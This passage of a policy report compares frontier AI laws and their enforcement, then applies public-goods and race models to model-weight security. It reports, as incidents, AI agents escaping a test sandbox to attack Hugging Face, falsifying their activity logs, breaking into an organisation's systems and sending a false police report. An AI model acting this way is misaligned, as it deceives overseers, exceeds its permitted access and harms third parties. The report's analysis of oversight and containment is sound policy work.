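| Theft protection | Adequate security for the model and its infrastructure | Publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights | Much the same as California | No specific duty; a general duty to reduce risks |
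| Incident reports | Without undue delay; within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Within 15 days; 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | Within 72 hours | Developers must have a system for monitoring and handling incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
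| Position in late 2026 | Penalties available since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |

The AI Act does not define "adequate" security. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, fills in some of the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter asks developers to state which attackers, including insiders, their defences should stop, and to build defences to match. It exempts a model from these security commitments if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act.

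California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects and follow it. One subject is how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company that promised to keep out only amateur hackers, and did so, would probably comply.

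Unlike the federal review, SB 53 covers companies' internal use of their own frontier models. Large developers must assess the risks of this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of these assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These duties could apply to a model that a company never intends to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2, if the model is above the threshold.

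The full set of duties applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a shorter report when it releases the model, and must report critical incidents. But the law's penalty clause names only the large developers.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The biggest remaining difference is New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind.

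South Korea's law requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to send the results to the science ministry. A company can be fined for violating these duties only if it ignores an order to correct the violation.

A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU. For a first violation, the same company could be fined at most $1 million in California or New York and about $20,000 in South Korea. The American and Korean fines are too small to influence a large developer's budget, so any effect these laws have must come mostly from publicity, lawsuits or the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

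### Which incidents California hears about

SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to tell the state about a theft that caused neither. Loss of control over a model counts under the same condition. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

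Earlier versions of the bill were broader. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors.

The attack on Hugging Face in July tested these definitions. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: nobody died or was hurt, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

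The second reason is more doubtful than the first. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but some of the agents also falsified parts of their activity logs without being asked. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the deception, though the agency that receives the reports did not read the law that way. The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

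The law's whistleblower section covers dangers from a frontier developer's models of any size. Safety staff could therefore be protected when they warn the attorney general about a catastrophic risk from a smaller model, even though the company would have no duty to report an incident involving that model. The law's list of critical incidents includes the theft of model weights when it leads to property damage.

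The EU's Code is better suited to theft and escape. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, including by the model itself, and two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure. But according to 高 (Gao, 2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Developers already had reporting duties in July, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for neglecting them. It is also unclear how far those duties apply to a model still in internal testing.

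### Enforcement so far

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That is probably a stronger threat than a fine, since a developer could lose its European customers.

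The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The schedule for the duties on general-purpose models did not change, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

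The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests show that the office is checking, but they are an early step, and the EU has not announced a fine or restriction on a frontier model for poor security.

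*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the US administration has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears that regulation will slow development. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

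An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 remains in force. Its drafters did plan for a federal law. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and California may let developers satisfy its incident rules by complying with an equivalent federal standard. The CSIS study also finds an emerging consensus around making developers publish safety frameworks, as SB 53 does, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

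### The models that compute thresholds miss

Lawmakers chose training computation because it is a rough guide to capability and a developer can estimate it before training starts. It has become a less reliable guide. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

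SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anthropic's figure also includes this later training, according to a clarification from the company's Sam McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The comparison is therefore fair, and most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under Californian law. They also fall below the thresholds in New York and South Korea.

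Anthropic has not said which of its models fall on each side of the line. In the same online discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5 used fewer. If these guesses are right, SB 53 does not cover Opus 4.6, an early version of which broke into a real organisation's systems in January. Anthropic would then have had no duty under the law to report that break-in, even if someone had been hurt.

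The EU's threshold is ten times lower, which makes a large difference here.

| Training computation | EU | California, New York and South Korea | Claude models that may belong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations | Covered | Above the threshold | Mythos, Fable, probably Opus 5.5 |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Some or all of Opus 4.5 to 4.8, possibly Opus 5 |
| Under 10^25 | Covered only if the Commission chooses the model | Not covered | Unknown |

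Some models in the middle row may fall below its lower limit, because many used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations and Anthropic has not said how much less. But a model would fall below the EU's threshold only if it used less than a tenth of California's, and the Commission could still designate it.

A company with even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer in California, but most of the duties apply only to models above the threshold. If Mythos is above it, Anthropic must publish risk assessments for Mythos and keep the promises it makes about the model in its framework. The company could legally leave a slightly weaker model that falls below the threshold out of the framework. In practice, Anthropic publishes safety documents for its smaller models too, so the gap matters most for a developer that does only what the law requires.

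Until recently, researchers worried more about thresholds covering too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

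A fixed threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross it, including some that are far behind the leaders. Meanwhile, better training methods let a leading developer build a dangerous model below it. Suppose such methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would then need only 10^25 in a little over two years, and would soon fall below the EU's lower threshold too. Raising the thresholds would cover fewer unimportant models but miss more of the important ones.

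Kumar and Manning examined one alternative, a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. Covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture about 14 to 16 models a year, a manageable number. This threshold would still miss an efficient model if another company had just trained a much larger one. A test of capabilities, such as the benchmark in Executive Order 14409, addresses the danger more directly, but the developer may not know until late in training whether the law applies.

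Computation is also hard for outsiders to check. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. An outsider relying on those estimates would have thought that SB 53 covered models it does not. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and the law instructs it to prefer definitions that people other than the developer can verify. The best solution is probably to keep computation as a first filter and add a power, like the Commission's, to designate capable models below the threshold.

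### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The suit concerns the July attack and how OpenAI described its precautions.

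The cover of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The two laws it cites are much older than frontier AI. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and constant monitoring, and that it broke its own internal policies. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped their test environment.

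The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 does not. Apart from its whistleblower section, SB 53 provides only for money penalties. In the current suit, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. One maximum penalty under SB 53 equals 400 of these fines, so an order to change practices is likely to matter more than the fines.

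OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and described its efforts since July as "extensive and transparent" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and the allegations are still untested.

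The complaint reveals that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The higher count is little guide to severity, since some losses of control may have been minor. But an official with the power to issue subpoenas obtained a fuller count than voluntary disclosure had. Bonta complains that OpenAI otherwise supplied mostly public material and heavily summarised accounts, so the state still lacks complete information despite this power.

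Private groups are using the same law more broadly. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy organisations ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite incidents including access to an Australian health database and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. If either suit succeeds, a court could impose containment rules on companies without any new statute.

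### Have companies changed their conduct?

Published safety frameworks are weak evidence that the laws work, because the frameworks came first. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that major developers had "already voluntarily established" them as best practice. Nearly all the policies that METR compared in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, covered the security of model weights.

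Signatures on the EU's Code are only slightly better evidence. The Code's Safety and Security chapter resembled what most signatories already claimed to do, although the Code's fixed reporting deadlines were new. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it remained subject to the Act itself.

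Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents developers have reported in California. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

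The uncertainty follows from the law's design. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In an early dispute in February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The watchdog group could not sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties.

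An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the July incident, and Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI argues that it could have led to measures that prevent such incidents. Audits might well have found weak sandboxes or missing monitoring, but they would have been less likely to find the unknown software flaw that OpenAI's agents used to get out.

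SB 53's defenders see it as a way to collect evidence for stronger rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach in which companies design their own safeguards and governments check the companies' claims about them. Ziosi acknowledges that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. So far the state has largely trusted companies' claims and done little to verify them. That may change. Two days after the suit, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Since the attack, OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has also called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

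Even a law that only requires what companies already do could be valuable if it stopped them from abandoning those practices, which they have reason to do when rivals are moving quickly. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if certain dangers approached.

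SB 53 would not have prevented this. A developer may weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. After that, the attorney general can hold it only to the weaker promise. The law makes it riskier for a company to publish a strong promise and ignore it in private, which is close to what Bonta accuses OpenAI of doing. But a cautious legal department might respond by making the promises vaguer.

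The EU is better protected when a company weakens its security commitments, because the Commission can decide that the company's security is inadequate whatever it has promised. That power could also reassure a developer such as Anthropic, which will not commit to SL4 security unless its rivals do the same. None of the four laws sets a security level that every developer must reach. The AI Office could come closest by stating which attackers a frontier developer's defences must stop, and then using its new powers to check that they do.

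## When do separate national efforts add up to global security?

If the European Commission's AI Office told developers which attackers their defences must stop, the order would bind only companies that sell in Europe. People elsewhere would benefit if those companies used the same defences everywhere, but not if a thief could take an equally capable model from a less careful developer. National measures can also reduce global security if they lead rivals to take more risks.

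### How protection crosses borders

National efforts add to global security most directly through products used in many countries. The developer of a closed model usually serves the same model to customers around the world, so a repair that one government prompts protects all of them, even if their own governments do nothing. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent worked this way, and so did the classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned worldwide in July.

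However, the repair doesn't protect a rival's model with the same weakness or private copies of the model's weights. One government's mistakes can also affect users in other countries. When the US government restricted Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, users everywhere lost the model.

A large market's rules can also spread to other countries. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies that sell in the EU must follow its rules, and they often apply those rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Foreign legislatures may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already comply. Bradford argues that the effect requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, customers who can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to make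 in several versions.

AI only partly meets the last condition. A company can't protect a model's weights for Europeans alone, because a thief who takes them from a data centre in Texas can use them anywhere. Training a separate model for Europe would also be expensive. But a company can easily send incident reports only to Brussels, or delay a product in Europe and sell it elsewhere.

The evidence for a Brussels effect on frontier security is modest. The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act overlap enough that a developer could write one safety framework to cover most of their provisions. A company is therefore likely to apply the strictest of the three to all its work. But the companies' frameworks came first, so legislators seem to have borrowed from companies at least as much as they influenced them. The clearest copying among governments has been between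 New York and California.

Governments can also share test tools and findings. UK AISI has open-sourced Inspect, its software for running tests, so a country with a small institute doesn't have to write its own. Shared findings can be just as useful. Anthropic searched its records and found break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A government that received incident reports and passed on the lessons could have the same effect, but California and the US government have so far published little of what they collect.

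### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. The traditional theory assumes that the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that for some goods the amount depends only on the smallest contribution, and for others only on the largest.

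Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer systems and illustrates it with a city's defences. If a wall's strength comes from the combined work of all its builders, the city's safety depends on their total effort. If attackers will climb over the lowest point, safety depends on the laziest builder. If the city has several walls and attackers must get past all of them, safety depends only on the highest wall.

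| Good | What sets the world's level | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incident information | Total effort: each new report adds something | Countries with less at stake leave the reporting to others |
| Test tools | Best effort: everyone can copy the best tool | Each country waits for another to build it |
| Theft protection for equivalent models | Weakest link: a thief needs only one copy | One careless developer exposes everybody |

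The other two kinds of security, misuse resistance and containment, are harder to classify. Misuse resistance is a weakest-link good, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model that will answer. Containment depends mostly on total effort, because each escaped agent does its own damage. If OpenAI's sandboxes had held in July, Hugging Face would have been spared regardless of what Anthropic's agents were doing. But if a single escaped agent could cause a global catastrophe, containment would also depend on the weakest link.

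Hirshleifer found that people fall less far short of the ideal contribution when the smallest contribution sets the level of a public good than when the total does, and further short when the largest contribution sets it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this with people who contributed in turn, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed it. People who slack in a weakest-link situation lower the level of the good for themselves, and nobody else can make up the difference.

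This makes the weakest-link problem in theft protection look less hopeless, but Varian's model shows a remaining difficulty. Each party has a ceiling on the security it will provide, which depends on how much it values a working system and what its own effort costs. It does best by matching the others up to that ceiling, beyond which extra security isn't worth the cost, so the party with the lowest ceiling sets the level for all. Parties with identical costs and benefits would voluntarily choose the ideal level. But real developers differ a great deal, and each additional one makes it more likely that somebody has a very low ceiling.

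Matching can also leave the parties stuck at a lower level of security. If every developer protects its weights at SL3, none can raise the world's security by moving to SL4 alone. If all were at SL4, a developer that could afford to stay there would have a reason to. Anthropic's conditional commitment to about SL4 is close to what Varian's model predicts.

A legal standard can move everyone to the higher level of effort. Varian finds that strict liability, under which a party pays for any failure even if it was careful, doesn't generally produce the right effort in weakest-link cases, because compensation can remove the other party's reason to be careful. A negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and only a party that fell below it has to pay, works better. It also gives the parties one level to aim for among the many possible ones.

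A country that acts first can have a similar effect if others can see what it has done. In Varian's model, when one party commits before the other, both end up at the highest level of effort that the less willing party would accept voluntarily. This is better than both being stuck at a low level, but going first doesn't increase how much effort the less willing party will accept.

Best-effort goods such as test tools need a different policy. It is efficient for whoever can build a tool most cheaply to build it for everyone, so Britain isn't necessarily wasting money when other countries use its work for free. The risk is that the world comes to rely on one supplier, and UK AISI's access to new models isn't guaranteed. Testing with those tools is closer to a total-effort good, because different testers find different flaws.

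### Five developers and a thief

Suppose five developers hold equivalent models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that all five keep their weights secure is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 41%.

| Change | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| One developer halves its risk | 37.7% |
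| One developer becomes perfectly secure | 34.4% |
| Three developers halve their risk | 30.6% |
| All five halve their risk | 22.6% |
| Three developers become perfectly secure | 19.0% |

Perfect security at one of the five companies reduces the world's risk by less than 7 percentage points, while halving the risk at all five reduces it by about 18. A government with authority over several developers is in a stronger position. The United States has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and if it could make all three perfectly secure, it would reduce the world's risk more than a worldwide agreement to halve the risk at each company would, although no one yet knows how to make a developer perfectly secure.

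Because a theft is permanent, the yearly risks build up. If five developers each face a 10% risk per year, the chance of at least one theft within five years is 93%. Halving every developer's risk lowers that to 72%, so it mostly delays a theft. The delay helps if the stolen model is out of date by then, or if defenders have used the time to repair their systems.

The developers in the example are also equally careful. If one of them had a 50% risk and the other four still had 10%, the total risk would be 67%. Eliminating the risk at the four careful developers would lower the total to 50%, while reducing the careless developer's risk to 10% would lower it to 41%.

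The assumption of independence leaves out several things, most importantly that thieves choose their targets. A state that wants any one of five equivalent models will try the least protected first. If one developer halves its risk, the thief may put more effort into the other four, and the total risk may barely fall. The example therefore probably overstates how much a country achieves by protecting only its own companies.

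Developers also share suppliers. Suppose all five depended on the same flawed component, so a thief would get either all their models or none. The chance of any theft would then be 10% instead of 41%, but a theft would take all five models. Repairing that component would protect all five developers, so a government that secures widely used chips or cloud software could do far more good than the table indicates.

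Finally, an attack on one developer can change the risk for the others. A thief who succeeds unnoticed can use the same method again, but a warning about an attempted theft at one company could help the other four block it. Sharing information about attacks is therefore one of the few ways a government can improve security at developers outside its jurisdiction.

Varian also considers an attacker who decides how hard to try. If the attacker's cost is higher than the defender's, relative to what the prize is worth to each, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to deter it. Otherwise, the defender must spend as much as it can and the attacker keeps trying. A company could face this second case if a hostile state values its model more than it does, which is a good argument for government help with theft protection.

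### How competition can cancel safety gains

The public-goods models assume that all countries want the system to be secure and disagree only about who should contribute. In a race, countries also want to beat each other, and one country's measures may change how much risk the others take.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one of the first formal models of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

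A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. It also lowers that payoff by ε/*n*, because the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway and is now more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than 1.

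More enmity and more teams both reduce safety in this case. With μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take no risk, while five teams accept a 60% chance of disaster. A government that responds to foreign progress by funding a new national competitor may therefore make its own citizens less safe, even if that competitor intends to be careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that subsidies for a safety-conscious developer don't reliably improve safety when its competitors are almost as careful.

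Information has a more surprising effect. For two teams and μ = 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know about capabilities | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks to catch up. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind also takes risks to stay ahead. If this is right, a government institute that publishes how close two countries' models are could make both countries less careful.

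That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. It measures a race's decisiveness by how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. Public information is still more dangerous than private information in very decisive races, but it is safer in less decisive ones, because states that discover they are far apart compete less and close rivals gain less by cutting corners.

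Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. American officials thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Credible information might have prevented some of that build-up. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the United States that it had a close rival and led it to speed up its own satellite programme.

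Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser as well as the winner can cause a disaster, and find them more dangerous. This fits AI better than the original model, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, without OpenAI first having to win a race.

Safer technology can also lead to more risk-taking. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that a safety breakthrough makes every AI model safer at its present level of performance, but also lets a company build a more powerful one for the same risk as before. Competing companies may use the whole safety gain to increase performance. In some versions of the SPT model, total risk rises, though Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Companies that already accept the risks of the most powerful system they can build have no further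 performance to gain, so for them a safety improvement always reduces risk.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of a safety gain competition might cancel. In the model, three companies race towards AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Making safety research 25% more productive would reduce that chance to 63% if the companies did not speed up. But they respond by raising the share of their computing power devoted to research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

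The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The direction of the result is more useful than the numbers. It suggests that competition reduces the benefit of a national safety programme but leaves most of it.

People in a simplified experiment also took risks in response to competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

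The players did not take significantly fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had chosen it, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which weakens the evidence. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

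### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger begins

Countries might still stop racing if they all feared the same catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested when such fear is enough. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, plus €20 that could not be spent on chips. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a large sum. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

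The researchers ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each.

| Version | Chips needed | Loss per player | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything certain | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Uncertain loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

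The incentives explain the collapse. When players know that the group needs 150 chips, an equal share is 15, which costs €6. If the other nine have bought theirs, a player who holds back saves at most €6 and loses €15. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1 and is worth €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the reduced risk plus the usual €0.05. It is worth €2 to the ten players together, so each would like somebody else to buy it.

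Pledges were also less reliable when the threshold was uncertain. With a certain threshold, 98% of players contributed at least what they had pledged, but with an uncertain one, most contributed less, and on average the groups fell short of even the lowest possible threshold.

Better science helps only if it is very precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg. No group avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but 40% did when it lay between 145 and 155. Hurlstone and colleagues ran their own experiment with 240 people in groups of six and narrowed the range halfway through the game. A warning within 10% of the average threshold increased cooperation, though not reliably, and a warning within 30% did not.

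In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI developers face the same problem because they disagree about where unacceptable risk begins. The paper adds that uncertainty about the consequences destroys cooperation too, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that it does not. Governments may therefore not need to agree on how bad a loss of control would be, but they do need a good idea of which systems could cause one.

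Government testing can supply some of that knowledge, for example by showing when a model becomes able to take over a hardened network. But the tests are far less precise than the experiments seem to require. Legal compute thresholds are precise, but they don't mark the point where danger begins.

The experiments give a reason to doubt that shared fear will be enough, although they tested students playing for a few euros rather than governments, and AI may have many danger points rather than one. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. The Commission's power to keep an unsafe model off the European market could put similar pressure on developers.

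### When acting alone helps

Critics of national AI rules often argue that they only help rivals take the lead. The American Enterprise Institute wrote that a unilateral ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration also cites the risk of falling behind, and warns that this reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

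The objection is weakest when applied to theft protection. A rival that steals a leading model gets the benefit of its training without paying for it, so a country that protects its models also protects its lead. Strong security slows research, but a country loses much more than a few months of its lead if its government lets a foreign intelligence service copy its companies' best model.

The benefits of repairs, test tools and better containment don't depend on rivals doing the same. A ChatGPT customer is safer after a repair even if no Chinese company makes one. These measures can also be quick. The American delays of June 2026 were probably too short to decide a race unless the competitors were nearly tied.

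For rules that slow development itself, the critics have a stronger case. In Gan's model, a company won't slow down alone because it bears only part of the danger it creates and fears losing the market. In a race, each of the three companies accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the total hazard by 0.083, which is 33 times the 0.0025 they would require under a common rule. The common rule would lengthen the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

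If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such audits can lower risk, but each company still gains as much from going faster as it would without them.

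Even a pause can serve a country's own interests if the country fears losing control of AI more than losing the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. The outcome depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, how far apart they are in the race, how much the winner gains and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible.

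| Situation | What the states do | Does a pause by one state help? |
|---|---|---|
| Both fear catastrophe most | Both pause | It is in each state's interest anyway |
| Each would pause if it trusted the other | Both pause or both race | Yes, if it persuades the other to follow |
| Only the leader fears catastrophe enough | The leader pauses and the other races | The leader's own risk falls, but it may be overtaken |
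| Both fear losing the race most | Both race | No, the pausing state is worse off |

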